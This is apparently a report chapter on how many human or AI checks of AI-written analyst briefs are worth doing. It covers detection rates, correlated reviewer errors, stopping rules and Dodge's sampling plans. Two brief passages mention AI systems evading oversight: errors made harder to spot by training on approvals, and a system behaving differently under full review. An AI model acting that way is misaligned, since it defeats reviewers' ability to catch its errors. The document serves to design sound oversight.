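Whether a check is worth doing often depends on what else the reviewer could do with the time. If the analyst has more unchecked drafts than they can ever get through, they should move on to one of those, because a first check of it saves 40 minutes on average and a second check of the brief saves only 8.3. The second check would be worth doing if the queue were empty. The volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders similarly wanted time spent on a round to count for more when readers qualified for that round were scarce.

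The loss from delay is harder to estimate because it can jump. Dalal and Mallows include the cost of not releasing the software in $f$, and the simplest version of their rule adds the same amount for every day. But if the investment committee meets at nine, a check that ends at half past eight may add no loss, while one that ends at half past nine is useless to the committee.

Checking also uses up attention. Suppose re-checking tonight's brief tires the analyst, so their detection probability falls from 0.8 to 0.75 for the next ten first checks. The extra missed errors would waste 25 minutes, much more than the 3.3 minutes the second check gains. Few reviewers could measure such a small decline. Distributed Proofreaders' volunteers found a smaller share of the errors in cleaner texts, but they couldn't tell whether people had become bored or the remaining errors were harder to find.

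If the committee would bear nine-tenths of the 1,000 minutes, even the first check would be worth only 4 minutes to the analyst, so the analyst would rather not check at all. People who bear the harm but don't do the checking have an incentive to ask for more checks. Kim and colleagues model a committee that votes on whether to proofread again, and show that majority voting can lead to too few readings or too many, depending on how the checking time and the harm from errors are divided among its members. The head of the desk should therefore set the rule by counting the time and harm for everyone affected, including people outside the firm.

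They don't need an exact figure for this. Lijo suggests reporting the level of harm from an error at which the decision changes, and leaving readers to judge whether the real harm is greater. In the running example, two checks are right if preventing an escaped error is worth between 600 and 2,975 minutes of checking, or roughly 10 to 50 hours. Judging whether a wrong debt figure falls in that range is much easier than putting it at exactly 1,000 minutes. The judgment is harder when someone could lose their home or their health because of an error, since people may reasonably disagree about how many hours of checking preventing that is worth.

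## Errors that repeated checks keep missing

A second check often finds fewer of the remaining errors than the 80% assumed in the case for checking the analyst's brief twice. The first check mostly removes the easy errors, so the ones it leaves are harder to see than average. An analyst who misread the column headings and accepted last year's debt figure may well misread them again.

Suppose the analyst always catches three-quarters of the system's errors, such as miscopied digits, but catches the others only 20% of the time. The first check still finds 80% of all errors, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. But it leaves only hard errors, so a second look by the same analyst finds just 20% of what remains. On average, that look saves

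$$0.0104 \times 0.2 \times 1{,}000 \approx 2.1 \text{ minutes}$$

instead of 8.3. Since it takes 5 minutes, the analyst should stop after one check, even though about 1% of accepted drafts are still wrong. A second clean look would lower the chance of an error only to 0.83%, compared with 0.21% if both checks were equally good at finding what was left. The analyst stops because another look would find little, which is no extra reason to trust the brief.

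### Why a constant detection probability misleads

Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, raised this objection to Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky's proofreading model a year after they published it. Most readers spot "adn" and "hte" much more easily than a misspelling in a long German journal title, and a wrong cross-reference between equations is harder still. If the detection probability $p$ varies between errors, the expected number left after $n$ readings is

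$$\lambda\,E[(1-p)^n] \quad\text{and not}\quad \lambda\,(1-E[p])^n$$

where $E$ means the average over all errors. By Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, the constant-$p$ figure is always too low after two or more readings.

The 60-page market reports averaged 10 errors, and each reading found 70% of those remaining. Suppose instead that three-quarters of the errors are easy to find, and that a reading finds 90% of those but only 10% of the hard ones. The first reading would still find 70% of all the errors on average.

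| Reading | Errors caught, constant $p$ | Errors caught, unequal $p$ | Errors left, constant $p$ | Errors left, unequal $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1.64 |

A three-hour reading was worthwhile only if it caught more than half an error. The reader should therefore stop after two readings instead of three and expect 2.1 errors to remain instead of 0.27.

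Unequal difficulty can also justify more readings. If a missed error wasted 600 hours instead of six, the optimal number of readings would be seven under the constant-$p$ model. If errors varied in difficulty, the same rule would give 38, because each reading would still have a small chance of preventing that loss. A sensible reader would instead look for the hard errors in some other way.

In Tierney's most striking example, detection probabilities follow a beta distribution (a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 6.59 and 0.73. The average detection probability is 0.9, and after four readings about 22 times as many errors remain as the constant-$p$ model predicts. Tierney's table lists the standard deviation as 0.05, but these parameters give about 0.10. With a true standard deviation of 0.05, the factor is only about 3.2. Even a factor of 22 can be harmless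 when the predicted number of remaining errors is tiny. If a report starts with 10 errors, 0.022 errors remain instead of 0.001.

### When a different check is worth more

After one clean check of the brief, another five-minute check is worthwhile only if it finds at least 48% of the errors that the first one missed. The analyst finds 20% of them on a second look, but a different method might find more.

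Suppose 6 of the 50 errors in 1,000 drafts are figures that the company corrected in a later filing. Comparing the brief with the original filing will never expose them, so they make up 6 of the 10 errors that this comparison misses. A five-minute search of later filings finds all six. This search would be a poor first check because it saves 6 minutes per draft, while the ordinary comparison saves 40. After the comparison, however, the search saves about 6.3 minutes per draft, three times as much as repeating the comparison.

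To choose the next check, the analyst needs to know which errors the last one tends to miss. Tierney recommends grouping errors that are about equally easy to find and counting each group separately. The counts can go out of date, especially because training on human approvals can make a system's errors harder for reviewers to see.

### Estimating what two readers missed

Two people who read the same document separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, gives a short derivation. Let $M$ be the unknown number of errors, and let the readers find each error with probabilities $p$ and $q$. One reader finds $a \approx Mp$ errors and the other finds $b \approx Mq$. If their detections are independent, they find $c \approx Mpq$ in common. So $M \approx ab/c$, and subtracting the $a + b - c$ errors that at least one of them found leaves

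$$\frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}$$

If one analyst finds 30 errors in a report and another finds 24, with 20 in common, they have found 34 together. The first found 10 that the second missed, and the second found 4 that the first missed, so an estimated 10 × 4 / 20 = 2 errors remain. The formula fails if the analysts find no errors in common. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* gives a variant that always produces an answer because it divides by one more than the number of common errors. It also notes that demographers were using the same method in 1949 to estimate numbers of births and deaths.

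Polya calls independence "an essential assumption", and it fails when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose the report also contains eight figures that the company later corrected in a filing neither analyst opened. The analysts would still find 30 and 24 errors, with 20 in common, and the estimate of remaining errors would still be 2, but the actual number would be 10.

The estimate can be far too low even if each reader has some chance of finding every error and the two never speak. In the market report with easy and hard errors, each reader would find 7 errors on average, and 6.1 of these would be found by both. The formula then gives about 0.13 errors remaining, but the true average is 2.1. Both readers find the easy errors, and the large overlap makes it look as though they have found nearly everything.

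Software engineers have tested such estimates on inspections of code and design documents. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates may be much too low. It recommends a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Few organisations will have four people read every AI draft. With two readers, a high estimate is a good reason to keep checking, but a low one is weak evidence that the draft is clean.

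### Planting errors to measure detection

Most of these calculations need a detection probability, which ordinary review records can't supply because they list only the errors that reviewers caught. An organisation can measure it by *seeding*, which means planting known errors in drafts and counting how many of them reviewers find. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI risk software, recommends seeding over the main alternative, which is to leave some outputs unreviewed and examine them later. Many regulated organisations can't do this.

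If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection probability is 80%. If they also find 40 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, so about 10 remain. But 20 planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the detection probability is about 58–92%, so the chance that a draft with one clean check is wrong could be from 0.4% to 2.2%. With 100 planted errors and 80 found, the interval narrows to 71–87%.

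The planted errors also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. If the head of the desk plants only mistyped digits, the result will show only how well analysts find mistyped digits. Errors that reviewers missed but someone found later are better examples to copy, though they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Someone must also remove the planted errors before a draft goes out.

Seeding can measure a re-check too. The desk would plant errors, let the first reviewer work as usual, and count how many of the planted errors the reviewer missed are found by the re-check. This takes many more planted errors than measuring the first check, since a first check that finds 80% of 100 leaves only 20 for the re-check.

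### What a second AI reviewer adds

The analyst's firm could have an AI model do the re-check, but the model that wrote the brief is likely to have the same blind spots when checking it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how well AI models check answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even when it wasn't told the source. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and found that checking by a different family of models improved results more than self-checking did. The benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike.

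Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure what repeated checks miss. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that wrote them found 56 of the errors in one review. In a second review, in a fresh session, it found 8 of the remaining 94 (about 9%). Another company's model found 29 of the same 94 (31%). If the two models' misses had been independent, the other company's model would have found about 40.

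Part of that advantage came from using a better reviewer, since the other company's model also found more errors on its own. Two reviews by that model found 52% of the errors, while the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be chance. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, and other runs gave lower totals for both pairings. The results still fit Tierney's warning, because the original model's reviews found 48% of factual errors but only 13% of failures to handle missing context.

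Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, so newer models may be less independent of one another.

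Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel of AI judges. If the average correlation between their errors is $\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth only

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. By this formula, adding a second judge is worth 0.44 of an independent vote and adding the ninth is worth 0.04. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on another task with clearer answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)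 reports a slightly better figure, with ten AI judges worth about 3.5.

Extra AI systems can still help when their errors overlap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch program and ran them on a million test cases (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, nearly four times the 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

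In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the correct answer often lost the vote. A reviewer with access to several models may therefore do better to open the source document whenever the models disagree than to accept the majority answer.

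Brand is also a poor guide to how much two models differ. In Kohli's panel, models from different families had errors almost as correlated as those from the same family. Tieman and Markou (2026) instead compared the patterns in 38 models' written responses in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. After allowing for chance, wrong answers overlapped about half as much in the pairs with the least similar patterns as in the most similar pairs. A firm could also compare models directly by planting errors and checking which ones each model misses.

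An AI reviewer may add more when the other reviewer is a person than when it is another AI. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people and 5% for a person and an AI. Twenty-six percent of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Overlap would probably be higher for the analyst's two-page brief, which gives reviewers far less to criticise than a scientific paper does.

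AI re-checks also need to catch far fewer errors to be worthwhile, because they take little human time. If the analyst spends an average of half a minute per draft dealing with the AI reviewer's flags, including false ones, the re-check needs to find only about 5% of the remaining errors. The firm can reasonably run one on every brief, as long as nobody treats a pass as strong evidence that the brief is right.

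### When reviewers rely on one another

A second reviewer can make the first less careful. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, and two analysts, whose misses are independent, would each find 80% of the errors by working carefully. Together they would miss 2. If each skims because the other will also check, and finds only 50%, they would miss 12 or 13, which is more than the 10 that one careful analyst would miss alone.

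Each analyst may have good reason to skim. If the two share the loss from escaped errors equally, checking saves the one who does it 20 minutes on average when the other doesn't check, but only 4 when the other does, which is less than the 5 minutes a check takes. So each would prefer to leave the check to the other, and if both expect the other to do it, neither will.

In their committee model, Kim, Lee and Shin give every reading the same detection probability and set aside free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's effort while making less of your own. The model therefore can't show whether members will read carefully. In the two worked examples, the majority chooses one reading too many or one too few, which raises the total cost by only about 1%, and skimming could easily raise it by more.

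The head of the desk can reduce the analysts' reliance on each other by giving them different jobs. If one compares the brief with the original filing and the other searches later filings, neither can assume the other has covered their part. When both do the same job, the second should finish before seeing the first one's notes. Song describes an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers worked in sequence, and those that could see previous conclusions only confirmed them.

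Hiding the notes doesn't help if both analysts get their ideas from the same AI system. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that peer reviews of the same paper increasingly make the same points, even when a detector doesn't flag them as AI-written. The study doesn't establish that AI use is the cause. But if both analysts ask the same chatbot where the errors are before they start reading, they will probably find many of the same ones, and Polya's formula will underestimate how many errors remain in the brief.

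## How much clean evidence justifies ending routine re-checks

Re-checking can waste time if accepted outputs rarely contain errors, even when it catches errors the first check missed. At the analyst's desk, someone re-checks every accepted brief, and the head of the desk wants to know when to stop.

The break-even error rate is the cost of a re-check, $c_1$, divided by the detection probability $p$ times the escape cost $c_2$. This gives 0.625%, the same as for a single brief. In the running example, 1.04% of accepted briefs are wrong, so the re-checks should continue. That share would fall to the break-even rate if about 3% of the system's drafts contained an error, instead of 5%.

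Manufacturers have long used a similar rule. Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) describes the version that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming published in 1986. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and no parts if it is below. Leaving the detection probability out of the ratio amounts to assuming that inspectors never miss a defect.

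The head of the desk can also decide without a detection probability. Re-checks are worthwhile as long as they find an error in more than $c_1/c_2$ of briefs, which is 0.5%, or one brief in 200. In the running example, they find an error in one brief in 120. The desk can count this rate directly, without having to estimate the errors that both checks missed, which nobody can count.

### How many clean re-checks are enough

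Suppose the developer improves the system and the desk's re-checks stop finding errors. How long must the re-checks find no errors before the head can end them?

If a share $q$ of accepted briefs is wrong and re-checks never miss an error, the chance that $n$ re-checks in a row are clean is $(1-q)^n$. The *zero-failure bound* is the error rate at which this chance is only 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.625%, the desk needs

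$$(1-0.00625)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00625)} \approx 478$$

Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-q)$ is about $-q$ when $q$ is small, $n$ is roughly $3/q$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and here it gives 480. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.625% or higher, the desk would see a record this clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.625%.

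If re-checks find only 80% of errors, $pq$ replaces $q$ in the formula, and the desk needs 598 clean re-checks. At five minutes each, that is about 50 hours of work.

Those 50 hours are about three times the 1,000 minutes lost when an error escapes, and this ratio follows from the break-even rate. The desk needs about $3/(pq)$ re-checks, and $pq$ equals $c_1/c_2$ at break-even, so it needs about $3c_2/c_1$ re-checks. At $c_1$ minutes each, they take about $3c_2$ minutes. Quicker or more thorough re-checks would change the break-even rate, but not the total time needed to show that accepted briefs are below it.

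For the same reason, a mistaken detection probability doesn't change the decision. Suppose re-checks find only 20% of the remaining errors because the analysts keep missing the same hard ones. Then 598 clean re-checks rule out only error rates above 2.5%. But the break-even rate at that detection probability is also 2.5%, so the head should still end the re-checks. The mistake matters if the head then tells the investment committee that fewer than 0.625% of briefs are wrong, or overlooks a different check that would find the hard errors.

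The zero-failure test often rejects good systems. If only 0.2% of accepted briefs were wrong, about a third of the break-even rate, the desk would still have only a 38% chance of finding no errors in 598 re-checks.

The head could accept weaker evidence. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats all error rates as equally likely. After $n$ clean re-checks, the chance that the next one finds an error is then $1/(n+2)$. This falls below one in 200 after 199 clean re-checks, or about 17 hours of work. Someone who initially expected one error in 120 re-checks, and gave that guess as much weight as 120 actual re-checks, would reach the same threshold after about 80 clean ones.

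Laplace's rule shows when the next re-check would take more time than it saves on average, while the zero-failure bound limits the chance of ending re-checks that still save time. The right standard depends partly on how many briefs are still to come. If the desk expects thousands more, it may be worth continuing past 199 re-checks, because finding an error would change how the desk treats all of them.

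### Why a better system may not mean cleaner accepted work

Lijo's model of checking time gives a reason to keep counting even if a new version of the AI system has a lower error rate. The model builds on the search theory that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If you search steadily with no idea where the target is, the chance that you haven't found it yet falls exponentially over time.

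After $V$ minutes of checking, a share $q_0 e^{-V/\kappa}$ of drafts contain an error the reviewer has not found, where $q_0$ is the system's error rate and $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error. In the next minute, the reviewer finds about $1/\kappa$ of these errors, and each one found saves the loss from an escaped error, $c_2$, minus the repair time, $R$. Further checking therefore stops being worthwhile once the share falls to $q^\dagger = \kappa/(c_2-R)$. The reviewer has to check for longer if the system has a higher error rate, but stops at the same escaped-error rate.

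In Lijo's main example, $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error counts as 600 minutes lost, so $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%. If the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. That share falls only once the system's own error rate is below 0.85%. So the head can't infer from a better benchmark score that accepted briefs contain fewer errors, because analysts may have checked less in response.

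They may also have cut back too far. If a reviewer thinks the error rate is $m$ times lower than it is, they save $\kappa \ln m$ minutes of checking but let through $m$ times as many errors. The extra errors cost $\kappa(m-1)$ minutes, so the net loss per draft is

$$\kappa(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

The same formula covers too little trust, with $m$ below 1. The losses are similar for small misjudgments but not for large ones. This table uses Lijo's $\kappa$ of 5 minutes and assumes that the system errs often enough for the reviewer to do some checking in every case:

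| Size of the misjudgment | Minutes lost if the reviewer trusts too much | Minutes lost if the reviewer trusts too little |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 times | 33.5 | 7.0 |

Wrongly ending re-checks similarly loses more time per brief than wrongly continuing them. An unnecessary re-check wastes at most five minutes, but if 5% of accepted briefs were wrong, dropping the re-checks would lose 35 minutes per brief. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before ending re-checks than before continuing them.

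Severe over-trust is easy to detect. A reviewer who underestimated the error rate tenfold in Lijo's example would let through errors in 8.5% of outputs, and would have only about a 1% chance of getting 50 clean re-checks in a row. However, 50 clean re-checks are far too few to show that the error rate is below break-even.

Some of these conclusions, including the exact size of the loss from over-trust, depend on the exponential detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the logarithmic formula for checking time failed and the escaped-error rate varied with the system. But Lijo proves that for any curve, over-trust never makes reviewers slower or their accepted work cleaner.

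The constant escaped-error rate also depends on reviewers setting a checking time in advance and using all of it. If they stop at the first error they find, about 0.84% of outputs go out wrong when the system's error rate is 2%, and 0.60% when it is 30%, so a better system would lead to slightly more escaped errors. The exponential curve also describes a search that can continue indefinitely, but a two-page brief contains a limited number of figures to check.

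### Lucky runs

People usually decide that a system is reliable after far fewer than 598 re-checks. Suppose 2% of accepted briefs are wrong, more than three times the break-even rate. The first 50 would all be correct 36% of the time, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. If re-checks miss a fifth of errors, the desk would see 50 clean results 45% of the time.

It is worse for the head to end re-checks after any 50 correct briefs in a row, because such a streak will eventually occur. At a 2% error rate, it takes only 87 briefs on average, even if re-checks catch every error.

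The head must therefore commit in advance to a single block of 598 re-checks. Suppose the desk finds one error in the block and the head extends it to 947 re-checks, because one error in 947 would also have justified stopping if that had been the plan. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of wrongly ending re-checks that are just breaking even. Trying the second plan after failing the first raises that chance to 7.6%.

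*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each look has at least a 5% chance of giving a misleading pass, whatever happened before, then 20 looks have at least a 63% chance of giving at least one, and a misleading pass is certain if the looks continue without limit.

### Tests that allow for looking as you go

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a quality-control test that lets inspectors look at the results after every item. It compares two hypotheses, which for the desk could be that re-checks find an error in 0.5% of briefs, the break-even rate, or in 0.1%, where they clearly waste time.

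The desk keeps a score that starts at 1 and shows how many times more likely the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. A clean re-check multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004, and an error divides it by 5. Under Wald's test, the desk ends the re-checks when the score reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and decides to keep them when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. Here $\alpha$ is roughly the chance of wrongly ending the re-checks and $\beta$ the chance of wrongly keeping them.

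With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, these limits are 16 and about 0.21. The desk could end re-checks after 692 in a row without an error. It would decide to continue them if it found an error in the first 13, or a second error within the first 415. Wald's test is useful because it can reach a decision early when the system is bad.

Other tests have no lower limit, so the desk can continue for as long as it likes. They use an *e-process*, a score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if the re-checks are still worthwhile, does not rise on average. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The desk can look at the score after every brief and stop the test whenever it wants, but it ends re-checks only if the score has reached 20.

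The score from Wald's test is an e-process. It reaches 20 after 747 clean re-checks, and each error adds about 400 to that number. The zero-failure test is a special case in which the second hypothesis is that re-checks never find an error. Its score reaches 20 after 598 clean re-checks, but a single error sets it to zero permanently. Wald's test needs about 150 more clean re-checks, and the desk can still pass it after an error. If 0.2% of accepted briefs were wrong, the desk would eventually pass Wald's test, but only after about 2,100 re-checks on average.

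The desk could save time by letting an AI model do some of the re-checks. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend Wald's test to choose between an AI judgment, a human check, or an AI judgment that a person then verifies. In their simulations, this cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. But the method assumes that human checks are always correct. The desk would also need people and the AI to check the same pilot sample, to learn how the AI's judgments go wrong.

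Cho and Sun apply an e-process to systems that write an answer, score it with an automatic checker and revise it. Each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to score well by luck. Their method therefore ranks each new score against those of past wrong answers that scored highly, so a high score counts for little if many wrong answers have matched it. The system releases an answer only when the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold.

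Cho and Sun tested their method with a small coding model that wrote ten programs in sequence for each of 178 Python tasks. The method used the results of 30 tests per program, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The model never wrote a correct program for 30 of the tasks, so any release for those tasks was false. A rule that released a program once its score was high and steady released one for 23% of those tasks, and a rule based on the model's confidence released one for 77%. Cho and Sun's method, set to allow false releases on at most 10% of such tasks, released none.

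It also released a program on 77% of the tasks that the model could solve, and all of these programs were correct. The steadiness rule released programs on 93% of those tasks and needed fewer attempts, but about 3% of its programs were wrong. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Zero false releases in 30 tasks is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so the experiment shows little beyond the method staying within its limit.

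### When errors become rare

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same break-even logic to decide when people should stop labelling test images for an image classifier. Labelling an image costs $c$, and finding one that the classifier got wrong is worth $v$. People start with the images the classifier is least certain about, and stop when its error rate on the last 20 labelled images falls below $c/v$.

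With $c/v$ at 5%, they stopped after labelling 23.5% of 10,000 images, having found 79% of the 1,196 errors. This was better value than labelling everything, but stopping only after 50 correct images in a row was better still, finding 90% of the errors with 33% of the labels.

When people labelled the images in random order, AdaStop's rule stopped them after about 1% of the images, when they had found about 1% of the errors. The rule requires an error rate below 5% over 20 labels, which allows no errors, so it stops the first time the classifier gets 20 images in a row right. At the classifier's 12% error rate, that takes about 100 images on average, and the rule stopped after about 110.

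The rule depends on errors becoming rarer as people work through the images. An analyst with a backlog of accepted briefs could meet that condition by re-checking the riskiest ones first. But briefs that arrive day by day aren't sorted by risk, and 20 of them are far too few to measure an error rate near 0.5%. Even when the ordering works, stopping means only that the remaining items aren't worth checking. In the image test, 251 errors remained among the unchecked images.

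The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a tool called optstop for ending tests early. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops a test when the estimate of how often a model succeeds is precise enough, or when more data no longer makes it more precise. In nine trial settings, this cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% with little effect on the scores.

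AISI warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because one rare success can be exactly what the test is meant to find. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how a string of failures can produce a confident estimate that a model can't do something it sometimes can. So if the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of its uncertainty range by five before checking whether the range is narrow enough to stop. By default, the original range must then be narrower than one percentage point instead of five. By the zero-failure arithmetic, this raises the requirement from roughly 70 failures in a row to roughly 350.

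The head of the desk is also looking for a rare event, but that event is an error. The safeguard applies only to low scores, so it would add caution only if the desk counted errors, rather than correct briefs, as successes. Even then, a range one percentage point wide could run from 0% to 1%, which doesn't show whether the error rate is below 0.625%. The safeguard also played no part in the nine trial settings, where the lowest success rate was about 5%, though Pilditch tested it separately.

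Pilditch's method is Bayesian, so its estimates depend on the data and the starting assumptions but not on why the testing stopped. Unlike Wald's test and e-processes, the method doesn't limit how often a desk would end re-checks wrongly. In Pilditch's simulations, ranges that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time contained it about 80% of the time.

### Whether the next outputs will be like the last ones

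All these methods assume that future briefs will resemble the ones the desk has re-checked. Baudin's calculations assume that a supplier's quality stays the same. Pilditch requires that the order of the results carry no information, and warns that a change in the model during testing can invalidate the decision to stop.

Small changes in the distribution of scores can also add up. Cho and Sun show that if the distribution differs from the expected one by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, and one step can multiply the evidence by at most $M$, the limit on false releases rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1+M\epsilon)^T$ after $T$ steps. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $M$ at 5, ten steps would raise a 10% limit to about 16%. After 100 steps, the limit would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

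A desk that accepts 20 briefs a week would need 30 weeks to collect 598 re-checks. The developer could easily replace the model in that time, and the early results would then apply to a system the desk no longer uses. A smaller desk may never collect enough evidence about any one version.

The mix of briefs also matters. If only 30 of the 598 were about banks, about 12% of bank briefs could still contain an error despite the clean record. To end re-checks for banks with the same confidence as for everything else, the desk would need 598 clean re-checks of bank briefs alone, which would take another 47 hours.

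## Checking only some outputs after full review ends

If the head of the desk ends all re-checking and accepted briefs get worse, nobody will notice until an error causes trouble. The desk can guard against this by switching to sampled review, which means re-checking a random share $f$ of the briefs.

Sampled re-checks lose time while the briefs are good. If 0.2% of accepted briefs are wrong, a re-check takes 5 minutes and saves 1.6 on average, so re-checking one brief in ten costs about a third of a minute per brief. In return, the desk finds out sooner if the error rate jumps. The average number of errors that escape before a re-check finds one is

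$$\frac{1}{fp} - 1$$

where $p$ is the detection probability. With $f$ at 10% and $p$ at 0.8, that is 11.5 errors. The error rate isn't in the formula because a higher rate makes errors escape faster but also makes the desk find one sooner.

If the desk re-checked 30% of briefs, only 3.2 errors would escape. For a desk that accepts 1,000 briefs a year, re-checking 30% instead of 10% would take about 680 more minutes a year and save about 8,300 minutes each time the error rate jumped. So 30% is better than 10% if jumps happen more often than about once every 12 years. Full review is better than 30% only if they happen more often than about once every 15 months. This assumes that nobody would notice a jump in some other way.

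### Dodge's plan for switching between full and sampled review

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a rule for when to use each kind of review:

1. Check every output until $i$ in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a random fraction $f$.
3. As soon as one of these contains an error, go back to step 1.

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the plan for goods on a production belt, where the inspector sets aside every defective item for correction. If each output has the same chance $q$ of being wrong and checks never miss an error, the share of outputs that nobody checks is, in the long run,

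$$\frac{(1-f)(1-q)^i}{f+(1-f)(1-q)^i}$$

Multiplying this by $q$ gives the share of outputs released with errors. The table uses $i = 100$ and $f = 0.1$, and its last two columns show the results if checks find only 80% of errors.

| Error rate | Checked, perfect checks | Escaped errors, perfect checks | Checked, 80% detection | Escaped errors, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 20% | 0.84% |
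| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 36% | 1.43% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 87% | 1.53% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 4.0% |

With perfect checks, fewer errors escape at an error rate of 5% than at 1%, because a larger share of outputs gets full review. At 1%, full review lasts 173 outputs on average and sampling lasts 1,000. At 5%, reviewers need about 3,360 outputs to get 100 clean ones in a row, and then find another error after about 200 more. The escaped-error rate peaks at about 1.09%, when 2.1% of outputs are wrong. Doubling the required run of clean outputs, $i$, to 200 would halve that peak.

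The limit no longer holds if reviewers miss some errors. They leave full review too early because some of the 100 outputs they judged clean are wrong, and they also let errors through during full review. If $p$ is the chance that a reviewer catches an error, the formula for the unchecked share still works with $pq$ in place of $q$, but the escaped-error rate becomes $q(1 - p \times \text{share checked})$. If 5% of outputs are wrong, six times as many errors escape as the perfect-check formula predicts.

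The figures are also long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found that the formulas were very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000 items. At 20 briefs a week, the desk would need about two years to reach 2,000.

Dodge assumed a constant error rate as well. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits escaped errors without this assumption, but the limit is different. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives it as

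$$\frac{1/f - 1}{1/f + i}$$

which is 8.2% in the example, more than seven times the limit for a constant rate. To reach it, every output would have to be right during full review and wrong during sampling, as if an "evil demon" were trying to outsmart the inspector. Ordinary changes in quality wouldn't follow that pattern, but an AI system that behaved differently when people were checking everything could come closer to it.

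Reviewers return to full review after a single error, which can be disruptive. Dodge and Torrey's 1951 revision has them continue sampling after one error and return to full review only if they find another in the next $k$ sampled outputs. With $k$ at 100 and perfect checks, reviewers would check 16% of outputs instead of 23% at a 1% error rate. At a 5% error rate, however, 0.48% of outputs would go out wrong instead of 0.25%. A further version has reviewers check the next four outputs after the first error, so they notice sudden deterioration sooner.

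### Choosing the riskiest outputs

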